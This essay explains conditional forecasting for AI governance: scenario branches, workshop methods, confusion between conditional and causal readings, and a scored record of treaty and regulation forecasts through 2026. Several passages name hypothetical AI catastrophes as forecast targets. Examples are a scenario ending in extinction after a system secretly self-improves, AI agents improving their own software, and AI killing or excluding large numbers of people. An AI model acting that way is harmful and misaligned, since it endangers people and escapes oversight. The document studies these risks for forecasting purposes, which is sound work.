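Conditional forecasts combine a scenario's account of how governments might sign a treaty with the kind of probabilities a forecasting tournament produces. The forecaster writes questions with resolution criteria for the scenario's main turning points and estimates how likely each outcome is. The forecaster then estimates the chance of a treaty if a given outcome occurs.

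### Adding up the branches

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a serious AI accident would change what governments are willing to sign. The forecaster gives such an accident a 30% chance by 2030. If it happens, a US–China treaty by then has a 25% chance, and if it doesn't, 8% (all invented figures). Writing $A$ for the accident and $T$ for the treaty, the overall chance is

$$P(T)=P(A)\,P(T\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(T\mid \text{not }A)$$

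$$=0.30\times0.25+0.70\times0.08\approx 13\%$$

Each product is the probability that a given branch occurs and ends in a treaty. The next table shows the effect of raising one input at a time by ten percentage points.

| Change | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| Accident: 40% instead of 30% | 14.8% |
| Treaty after an accident: 35% instead of 25% | 16.1% |
| Treaty without an accident: 18% instead of 8% | 20.1% |

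The estimate that assumes no accident affects this forecast the most, because that scenario is more likely. The probability of an accident affects it the least, though the accident is probably what people would argue about.

The formula can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. The overall chance of a treaty has to lie between 8% and 25% whatever the chance of an accident, so a person who accepts both of those figures but gives a treaty a 5% chance has made a mistake. To include whether a treaty lasts, a forecaster can multiply each branch by a separate chance that the treaty holds. If a treaty signed after an accident had a 60% chance of holding for five years and any other treaty had a 40% chance, the chance of a treaty being signed and then holding for five years would be about 7%.

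The dates in conditional questions need to be chosen carefully. An accident in December 2030 would leave no time to negotiate a treaty. A treaty signed in 2028 would be counted in the accident branch if an accident followed in 2029, even though the accident did not cause it. A better first question is whether a serious accident will happen before the end of 2028 and before any treaty.

### AI Pathways

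In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, tried to connect scenarios to forecasts in a two-day workshop. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes four futures for 2030 that the organisers wrote beforehand. The futures differ in how fast AI improves, how many developers lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

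In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop at systems not much more capable than GPT-4. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational body runs the only superintelligent system and supports a global agreement against rivals. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling. "Crash on Takeoff" ends in extinction after a company secretly lets a system improve itself.

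Experts then listed developments that would make each future more likely. The organisers ranked these developments and wrote questions about policies and company decisions relevant to the top 20 or so. About 20 people took part, in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and the published figures are the medians of their answers.

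Enough time has passed to judge some of the forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US developers must report large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | Happened, then reversed |
| A US president publicly opposes AI racing, by 2025 | 8.5% | Did not happen |
| Limits on computing power, by 2027 | 15% | Have not happened |
| Three of the largest developers jointly commit to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Depends on the wording |
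| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Open |

President Biden ordered compulsory reporting of the largest training runs in October 2023, five months after Aldred's report, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 15% forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.72 if the question was whether the government would introduce such a requirement, but a score of 0.02 if it was whether one would be in force at the start of 2026.

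The forecast on developers has the same problem. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That is a joint commitment to constrain development under some conditions, but a judge who wanted an actual slowdown would say no, because the companies went on building more capable models. Later events haven't settled it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for "pacing the frontier", with independent evaluators inside the companies and common safety standards, but a call from one company's head doesn't amount to a commitment by three companies.

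The treaty forecast has four years left. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 wouldn't meet its conditions, because a warning about an accident reveals little about anyone's training runs.

Aldred reports how likely the participants thought particular policies were but gives no probabilities for the four futures, so a reader can't add up the branches to get the chance of an international agreement in 2030. The Foresight Institute later published two scenarios for 2035 under the same name, AI Pathways. *Two new AI futures mapped out* says the institute worked with Metaculus to turn the scenarios' key milestones into forecasting questions, so readers can at least check whether those events happen by the dates given.

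### A workshop on who builds advanced AI

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave every branch a probability. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The answer matters for treaties because a government can promise restraint directly if it runs the leading project, but otherwise has to make private companies comply.

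A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Participants assumed that the system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035.

The workshop used the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's reasons, but IDEA doesn't push them to agree. Over three hours online, the participants:

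1. practised giving probability ranges and went through the definitions
2. made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons
3. saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and then data on past technologies
4. discussed their disagreements with a facilitator
5. made final forecasts, which the researchers averaged.

| Who builds the system | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories coordinated by the government | 14% |
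| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company compelled by law | 3% |
| Any government-led project | 34% |

The forecasters gave a government-led project an average probability of 28%, and the policy experts gave it 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, it ran from 11% to 61%. If there was a government-led project, participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying that by the participants' overall average for a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of one under military or intelligence control.

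Anderson-Samways and Delaney checked whether each person's five branches added up to that person's overall forecast. The sums matched for seven of the eleven people, were off by one percentage point for three, and were off by eight points for the last. Any panel could easily run this check, which shows that people understood the question but not that their forecasts were right.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past AI developments. A statistical tool that treated all five classes as equally relevant gave a 59% probability of government leadership for the new system. The participants' forecasts stayed much closer to the rate for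 past AI developments. That seems sensible given how far private companies already lead, but the answer again depended heavily on the choice of class.

Eight participants raised their forecasts because of the data. Even so, initial forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones ($R^2=0.9$), and Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop changed few minds. The individual changes were small on average, which supports this conclusion better than the $R^2$ does. The $R^2$ shows only that people who started with higher forecasts than the others mostly finished with higher ones too. It would be 1 even if all eleven people had added 20 points or moved halfway towards the group's average.

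A forecaster who uses the 34% in a larger calculation must account for its condition. If the chance that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035 is 60% (an invented figure), the chance that it appears there by then through a government-led project is about 20%.

### Finding the questions that would change minds

In both workshops, the organisers judged which branches were worth forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, they asked each person for the probability of this outcome, then for events at least 10% likely that would change that probability a lot. Most interviews covered three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, so that the answers formed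 a tree. A team then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would move the forecast a long way. To combine the two, McCaslin and colleagues use a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability $p$ it is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is zero when the answer is certain and highest at 50%. Let $u$ be the present forecast of the distant outcome, $u_1$ the forecast if the nearer event happens, $u_0$ the forecast if it doesn't, and $c$ the chance of the nearer event. The share of the uncertainty that the nearer event is expected to remove is

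$$1-\frac{c\,H(u_1)+(1-c)\,H(u_0)}{H(u)}$$

For the invented treaty, learning whether there has been a serious accident would remove about 6% of the uncertainty. Another event might raise the chance of a treaty from 13% to 60% but have only a 2% chance of happening. Learning whether it had happened would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty, even though it sounds far more important than the accident, because it will probably never happen.

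Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction by AI very unlikely, rated 13 of the new questions. Seven of them also rated a comparison set of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.13% for a platform question on restricting computing power.

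The ninefold difference is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the 13 had already been selected using quick estimates, largely from the same superforecasters, whereas the platform questions were included because they were popular. One respondent could also dominate an average. The second-ranked question, on AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or travel, averaged 3.6%, but one respondent rated it at 25%. That respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold. The popular questions weren't designed to reveal anything about extinction, but it is still useful to know that a question's popularity indicates so little about its value as a warning sign.

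Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four leading questions, which had to add up to 100%. Their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times higher if all four bad events happened, and would fall to 0.3 times its starting level if none did. Between the main survey in 2023 and this exercise in 2024, the group's average estimate had risen from about 0.25% to 0.94%, entirely because two members had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether news about AI or the exercise itself caused the increase. The experiments on splitting events into vivid parts give good reason to worry that it was the exercise.

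The method can be applied to questions other than extinction. A foreign ministry could ask its specialists which events before 2028 would most change their forecasts of a US–China treaty by 2035, then have its analysts focus on the highest-scoring events.

### What a conditional probability leaves out

A conditional probability describes how likely an outcome is once a forecaster learns that something has happened, not how likely it would be if a government made that thing happen. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets only give conditional probabilities.

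One event can help predict another without influencing it. Suppose US–China relations have a 40% chance of being good and a 60% chance of being bad. If relations are good, an emergency hotline on AI is 80% likely and a treaty is 20% likely. If relations are bad, a hotline is 20% likely and a treaty is 2% likely. The hotline has no influence on the treaty, but a forecaster who learns that a hotline exists should still consider a treaty more likely, because good relations make both more likely.

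| | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|
| If there is a hotline | 15% |
| If there is no hotline | 5% |
| If someone installs a hotline regardless of relations | 9% |
| If someone prevents a hotline regardless of relations | 9% |

The conditional forecasts of 15% and 5% are both correct, but an official who read them as advice would spend money on a hotline that does nothing for the treaty. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society that lets prediction markets choose its policies and makes a wrong decision for a similar reason.

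Knowledge of a policy's likely effect can also distort a conditional probability. In an example from *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a law would raise that by either three or five percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and passes the law only if the answer is five. The event therefore has a 10% chance given that the law passes, but passing the law without the study would raise the chance to only 9% on average.

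AI Pathways shows how tempting the mistake is. Its participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would start improving their own software if the United States did not restrict how language models call on themselves, and 67% if it did. Aldred suggests that, for anyone worried about such agents, raising the chance of the restriction could therefore have a high impact. Other figures from the workshop make that doubtful. Participants gave the restriction a 7% chance by 2027, and a 5% chance of coming together with export controls on models, in which case the risk was 60%. For all these numbers to be consistent, the restriction on its own would have to go with a risk of about 85%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore belongs to worlds in which the government also passed a second, tougher measure. (The 85% is sensitive to rounding, and the medians may come from different people.)

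Confounding can also hide a policy's benefits. If limits on computing power halved the risk of catastrophe, but governments adopted them only when the risk had doubled, forecasters would report the same risk with and without limits, and the limits would score zero for informativeness. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so the low score for computing restrictions is not evidence that the restrictions are useless.

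This doesn't affect the calculation that gave 13%, which needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, whatever the reason that accidents and treaties go together. But it would be a mistake to use the 25% to argue that an accident would lead governments to negotiate. The CFR respondents, who mostly expected an accident to make governance more coherent, were answering that causal question, so their answers can't simply be put into the formula.

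A panel that wants advice can ask for it more directly by forecasting the treaty separately for good and bad relations, with and without the hotline. In the invented case, these forecasts would show that the hotline makes no difference. The panel can also ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to install the hotline, since a coin toss doesn't depend on relations. Forecasters may find that hard to imagine, and nobody will ever run the experiment for treaties.

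### Forecasts that nobody scores

If no serious accident happens by 2030, nobody can test the 25% forecast that a treaty would follow one. Prediction markets cancel the bet in this case. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a trader who pays 12 cents for a conditional contract and gets the money back if the condition isn't met.

In AI Pathways, participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. They defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that draws a public statement of concern from a leader or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. No such disaster seems to have occurred in time, so only the 10% forecast can be scored. The 30% forecast, which supports the workshop's recurring theme that a frightening incident would make governments act, remains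 untested.

The problem grows with the number of branches. In a tree with 16 combinations, 15 never happen. Forecasters who know this have less reason to think hard about unlikely branches, even though governments may want the most help with those. A forecaster who is badly wrong about what would follow an accident can still build up an excellent record in years when no accident happens.

Organisers can score the combinations instead. In the invented case, a forecaster would give 7.5% to an accident with a treaty, 22.5% to an accident without one, 5.6% to a treaty alone and 64.4% to neither. One of the four must occur, so organisers can always score the forecast. But if neither an accident nor a treaty happens, the score mostly reflects the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome. A fuller test would need many conditional questions on different subjects. If 100 questions each had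 a condition with a 10% chance of being met, organisers could score about ten of them, and those ten could show whether a forecaster's conditional judgements are accurate.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a test that can be run before 2100. When their questions for 2030 resolve, they can check whether the forecasters change their estimates of extinction risk by as much as they said they would. This would show whether people can predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are right.

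### The branch that isn't on the list

"Accident" and "no accident" cover every possibility, but most sets of scenarios don't. If a panel's named scenarios have a combined probability of 70%, and a treaty has an average chance of 10% within them, those scenarios contribute 7 percentage points to the treaty's overall probability. The remaining 30% could contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, so the overall probability is between 7% and 37%. Treating the named scenarios as if they totalled 100% hides this range.

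A list of scenarios can cover everything within its definition and still leave out important developments. The IAPS participants said that the list of five forms of government-led project was complete. In 2026 the US government got involved in other ways, through voluntary access to models before release and an accord on audits. Neither meets the workshop's definition of a government-led project, so both fall under the 66% probability given to no such project. The forecast is consistent with these arrangements, but its detailed breakdown covers neither of them.

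A branch can also depend on an assumption that fails before anyone has scored the branch. Participants wrote a story for "The Pause Perdures" to explain how the pause might come about. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was almost exactly right. The United States then leads the way to a treaty limiting training runs, and China accepts in return for access to chips. China is at least five years behind in the story and hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4, but Chinese developers had actually matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024. A treaty is still possible, but China would negotiate from a much stronger position, and a forecast that relied on the story's bargain would need to be redone.

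Panels can add a branch for "something else" and require forecasters to give it a probability. Forecasters must then estimate the chance of a treaty within a branch that has no description, and a base rate is probably the best available guide. The invented case already has such a branch, since its 8% must cover every route to a treaty that doesn't begin with an accident. If a forecaster had overlooked a 10% chance of a broad bargain between the two leaders, and that bargain would make a treaty 50% likely, the 8% should have been about 12% and the total 16%. The forecaster should also look for overlooked obstacles, because finding only new routes to a treaty will always raise the estimate.

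## Forecasts about AI governance and how they have turned out

Forecasters have been giving probabilities for AI laws and treaties since about 2021, and some of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026. Most of the forecasts come from public websites where anyone can take part, and several questions drew fewer than 20 people. There are too few outcomes to judge the forecasters' skill with much confidence, but the record does show which events people thought were worth forecasting.

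### A treaty between the United States and China

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened on 12 March 2024. It covers any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development", with deadlines at the start of 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. A second question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, has an easier condition because the two countries only have to sign the treaty.

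| Date of forecast | Condition | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Both are parties | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | Both are parties | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | Both are parties | 16% | 25% | – |
| December 2024 | Both have signed | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| January 2025 | Both have signed | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| August 2025 | Both have signed | 26% | 40% | 50% |

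In late 2024 forecasters gave each condition a 1% chance of being met by the start of 2025, and neither was met. The later deadlines are still open. Few people made these forecasts. Metaculus showed 19 forecasters on the signature question in January 2025, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the source of the August 2025 figures, lists 26 for signature and 22 for becoming parties.

The two sets of figures don't fit together well. In August 2025 the chance of both countries being parties by 2030 was 16%, about 62% of the 26% chance that both would have signed. If signatures were equally likely at any time before 2030, about 62% of them would come at least 20 months before the deadline. The forecasts would then be consistent only if ratification were almost certain and took less than two years. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and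 neither has ratified it. An American president can join some agreements without a Senate vote, which would make ratification quicker, but 16% still looks too high relative to 26%.

The long-range figures also show the error that Tetlock and colleagues found in forecasts of nuclear proliferation, where people raised their estimates too little when the period was longer. The October 2024 forecasts imply a 4.2% yearly chance of a treaty up to 2030, 2.6% from 2030 to 2035 and 2.1% after that. If the yearly chance stayed at 4.2%, the chance of a treaty by 2040 would be 48% instead of 37%. Some decline is reasonable, since five years without a treaty would be evidence that treaties are harder to make than forecasters had thought, but it is less obvious that the yearly chance should halve.

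Forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025. Their probability that a treaty would be signed by 2030 fell from 35% to 26% in eight months, while the passing of time without a treaty would have lowered it only to about 31%. One possible reason is the new Trump administration's emphasis on promoting innovation, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes. But there were only about two dozen forecasters, so a few people changing their minds could also explain the fall.

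The latest available figures are from a year before the September 2026 agreement to hold an AI dialogue, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's expectations. A forecaster who thought such a dialogue was twice as likely if a treaty was coming as if one wasn't would raise their probability of a treaty from 16% to about 28%. That increase may be too large, since Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the talks to take at least one to two years and not to end in a single bilateral arms-control treaty, partly because neither government has given one agency clear authority over AI risk.

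Forecasters on two smaller Metaculus questions also thought treaties unlikely. In *US-China AI Treaty*, 11 people gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The first condition was met and no treaty followed, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the 5% forecast. In *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), 48 forecasters gave the United States a 5% chance of signing a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

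### The expert panel's near miss

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most careful attempt so far to collect expert forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields who answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

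One of the panel's early questions asked, in effect, how panel members would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The survey question closest to AI governance was in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts and superforecasters forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

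People who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and took this as a sign that AI systems had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the EU might act first, since its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

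On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic then withdrew both models from every customer, according to the background to Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026*, a question on a play-money prediction market. The institute ruled that the directive did not count, because the criteria required a restriction on release and Anthropic had released the models earlier that month.

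A case that met the timing condition came two weeks later. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reported that the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model the same day. The institute had said it would watch GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met the criteria.

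| Event in 2026 | Came before general release? | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | No | Binding order |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 June | Yes | Request, which OpenAI followed |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases, 30 November | Yes | None reported |

Whether GPT-5.6 counts depends on whether a government request to limit a release is a restriction. A company that needs the government's goodwill, and has just seen a rival receive a binding order, may not feel free to refuse. But if requests count, whoever judges the forecast would have to decide how much pressure turns advice into a restriction. Nothing up to early December met the criteria on a strict reading. On a loose reading, the event happened within about two weeks of the survey's close, although the median expert had given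 it only a 25% chance of happening by 2028, and that forecast would score 0.56.

The autumn's events fit the argument that companies would restrain themselves. Google withheld its most powerful model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. No government imposed these measures, although each kept a powerful system from the public for a time.

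Wave 9 also provides a better estimate of the chance of a serious AI accident, which the previous section had to invent. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. If one did occur, the median chance that it would happen by 2031 was 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Using 16% instead of 30% in the previous section's invented calculation lowers the overall chance of a treaty from 13% to 11%. The 16% is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.

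Most respondents to the CFR survey expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent. But on Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Both could be right, because governments can cooperate more than before and still do too little.

### Laws and export controls in Washington

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a public forecasting site called the RAND Forecasting Initiative until recently. One of its questions, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, covered advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing and the weights of AI models. To count, the controls had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025 and apply broadly, not just to one country or organisation. The final crowd forecast was 5%, and no such controls followed, so the forecast's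 Brier score was 0.0025.

That excellent score is mostly due to the passage of time. The crowd's forecast fell from 55% on 9 May to 29% on 24 October and 10% on 13 December, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative figures. The May figure is calculated from the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which shows how far the crowd had moved since one participant's last visit.

| Date | Crowd forecast | Brier score | Forecast if the 55% had shrunk steadily with time |
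|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2025 | 55% | 0.30 | 55% |
| 24 October | 29% | 0.08 | 21% |
| 13 December | 10% | 0.01 | 6% |

The last column assumes that the daily chance of new controls never changed. The crowd lowered its forecast more slowly than this assumption implies, so its improvement doesn't show that it had learned anything except that the controls had not arrived. The May forecast was the one a company could have used to plan its purchases, and it was worse than answering 50%.

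The early optimism was reasonable because the administration dropped the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule that month and said it would issue a replacement. The US issued its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, more than ten months after the question closed. Forecasters who expected new controls were wrong about the date, and they might have scored much better if the deadline had been December 2026.

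In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked whether Congress would pass a law before 2026 that placed binding requirements on AI systems or their development. Executive orders and research funding did not count, and the question's background treats the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on publishing intimate images without consent, as a law about content. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance, and Congress passed no qualifying law.

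Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contest, held on Metaculus, included a similar question for 2026, except that an executive order would also count. The full criteria appear in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which copies the question. The law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on private developers or deployers because of a model's general capabilities. Requirements for a particular use, such as medical advice, would not count.

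A second Manifold market on the question stood at 37% in January 2026, but only three people had traded in it. The market with 34 traders was at 26% in May. That month the White House said it was studying an order under which new models would have to be "proven safe" before release, and an automated trader that had earlier put the chance at 12% raised its estimate to 45%. The June order set up a voluntary scheme, and by July the 820 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance at 21%. The September accord was also voluntary, and Anthropic's chief executive was still calling for compulsory testing on 30 November, so the answer will very probably be no.

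Even 21% was a marked increase from the previous year. In August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), forecasters gave a 35% chance that the federal government would make safety checks compulsory before 20 January 2029. Spread evenly, that is about 6% per half-year. The contest forecast for the second half of 2026 was more than three times as high, even though its criteria were narrower. The events of May and June had evidently persuaded people that binding rules were close.

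In June, a Manifold market with seven traders gave a 35% chance of a binding federal law or agency rule on Mythos-class models by the end of the year. One automated trader estimated 15–18%, because agencies normally publish a draft rule and take comments before issuing the final one, and in mid-June it could find no draft under way. It put the chance of an act of Congress in an election year at about 3%. The automated trader's forecast looks better than the market's, and it didn't require a view about how dangerous the models were.

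The June directive to Anthropic would not have satisfied any of these questions. The Astral Codex Ten contest required a statute or an executive order, and the directive was neither. Manifold's market on Mythos-class models, written a few days after the directive, excludes it by name. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered frontier models from November 2025 to July 2026, a period that included the directive, but excluded controls on a single organisation. A reader who saw only the resolutions would not learn that a government had forced a company to withdraw its best models worldwide.

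### The passage of the EU's AI Act

Forecasters did well on the EU's AI Act, though mostly when the result was nearly known. PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act*, asked Metaculus users more than two years in advance. The final community forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days later than the actual date of 21 May, but by that spring the remaining votes were largely a formality.

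RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) opened the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* while governments still disagreed about such rules. The forecast ended at 99% with 92 forecasters, and the question resolved yes in July 2024. Negotiators had settled the matter in December 2023, so the final forecast is little evidence of how well people forecast the negotiations.

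Forty people answered Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), which set a deadline of 25 May 2024 for publication in the EU's official journal. Their final forecast was a 16% chance of meeting that deadline. The Act appeared on 12 July, seven weeks after it.

The one bad miss was also about the EU. Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, about a body to oversee the Act, stood at 32% in September 2024, and Manifold resolved it yes the following January. That resolution is questionable because the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, is part of the European Commission and not a separate agency, and the Commission had set it up months before the 32% forecast. One participant had asked how the market would treat such unclear cases. Only five people traded, and the miss may be due more to the question's wording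 than to their judgement.

Manifold also has a market on whether the EU or a member state will announce formal enforcement action in 2026 against a company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose models. It stood at 63% in May. A formal request for information would count, so a yes resolution would not mean that a company had broken the law.

### Nuclear command and the world in ten years

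In 2022 Metaculus began a project on AI and nuclear weapons with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* lists some of the project's questions. One is whether the United States or China will have built a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, into its nuclear command system before 2028. Because such facts are secret, whoever judges the question may use public information available as late as 2038. Others concern whether China will test a nuclear weapon or drop its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

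In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which Sandia National Laboratories calls the most significant result of the two countries' talks on AI up to then. None of the listed questions is about an agreement of this kind. The question about neural networks can't test whether the two countries are keeping the agreement, because a network that sorts radar signals would be enough for a yes, even if it controlled no weapon.

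The Atlantic Council surveys strategists every year about the decade ahead. *Welcome to 2036* draws on responses from nearly 450 experts in November and December 2025. Its opening summary mentions China overtaking the US economy, a war over Taiwan and AI matching or surpassing human abilities, but no agreement on AI. The previous edition, *Global Foresight 2025*, looked ahead to 2035. Neither edition's ten-year questions can be scored yet, and as with the CFR survey, the share of respondents who chose an answer is not the probability of that outcome.

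On Metaculus, 93 forecasters gave a 12% chance that the group that builds the first artificial general intelligence will be part of a government project. The IAPS workshop's average estimate was higher, at 34%, for a government-led project to build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Excluding voluntary contracts with a private company, which Metaculus forecasters might not count as government projects, lowers the workshop's figure only to 25%. The remaining gap could reflect the difference between the two AI systems, the workshop's assumption that the first such system appears in the United States by 2035, or the choice of participants.

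### The record so far

The table compares these forecasts with a rule that gives a 0% chance to anything new. For open questions, the table shows the scores that would result if the answer is no.

| Event | Forecasters and date | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | "No change" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus, October 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
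| US and China sign an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| US–China AI treaty, given a TikTok ban or sale | Metaculus, 11 people | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open, 40 people, final | 16% | No | 0.026 | 0 |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | RyanBeck and colleagues, 92 people, final | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 | 1 |
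| New EU agency for the AI Act before 2025 | Manifold, 5 people, September 2024 | 32% | Yes (disputable) | 0.46 | 1 |
| Broad new US export controls on AI, May–December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0 |
| US federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| US AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus, 820 people, July 2026 | 21% | Open | 0.044 | 0 |
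| Binding US rules for Mythos-class models in 2026 | Manifold, 7 people, June 2026 | 35% | Open | 0.12 | 0 |
| US lifts its main AI chip controls on China, or firms from both countries build a leading model together, in 2026 | Manifold, 18 people, May 2026 | 16% | Open | 0.026 | 0 |
| EU enforcement action against a leading developer in 2026 | Manifold, 11 people, May 2026 | 63% | Open | 0.40 | 0 |
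| US compels AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, August 2025 | 35% | Open | 0.12 | 0 |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 50% | Open | 0.25 | 0 |
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2030 | Metaculus, 22 people, August 2025 | 16% | Open | 0.026 | 0 |
| US and China sign an AI treaty by 2030 | Metaculus, 26 people, August 2025 | 26% | Open | 0.068 | 0 |
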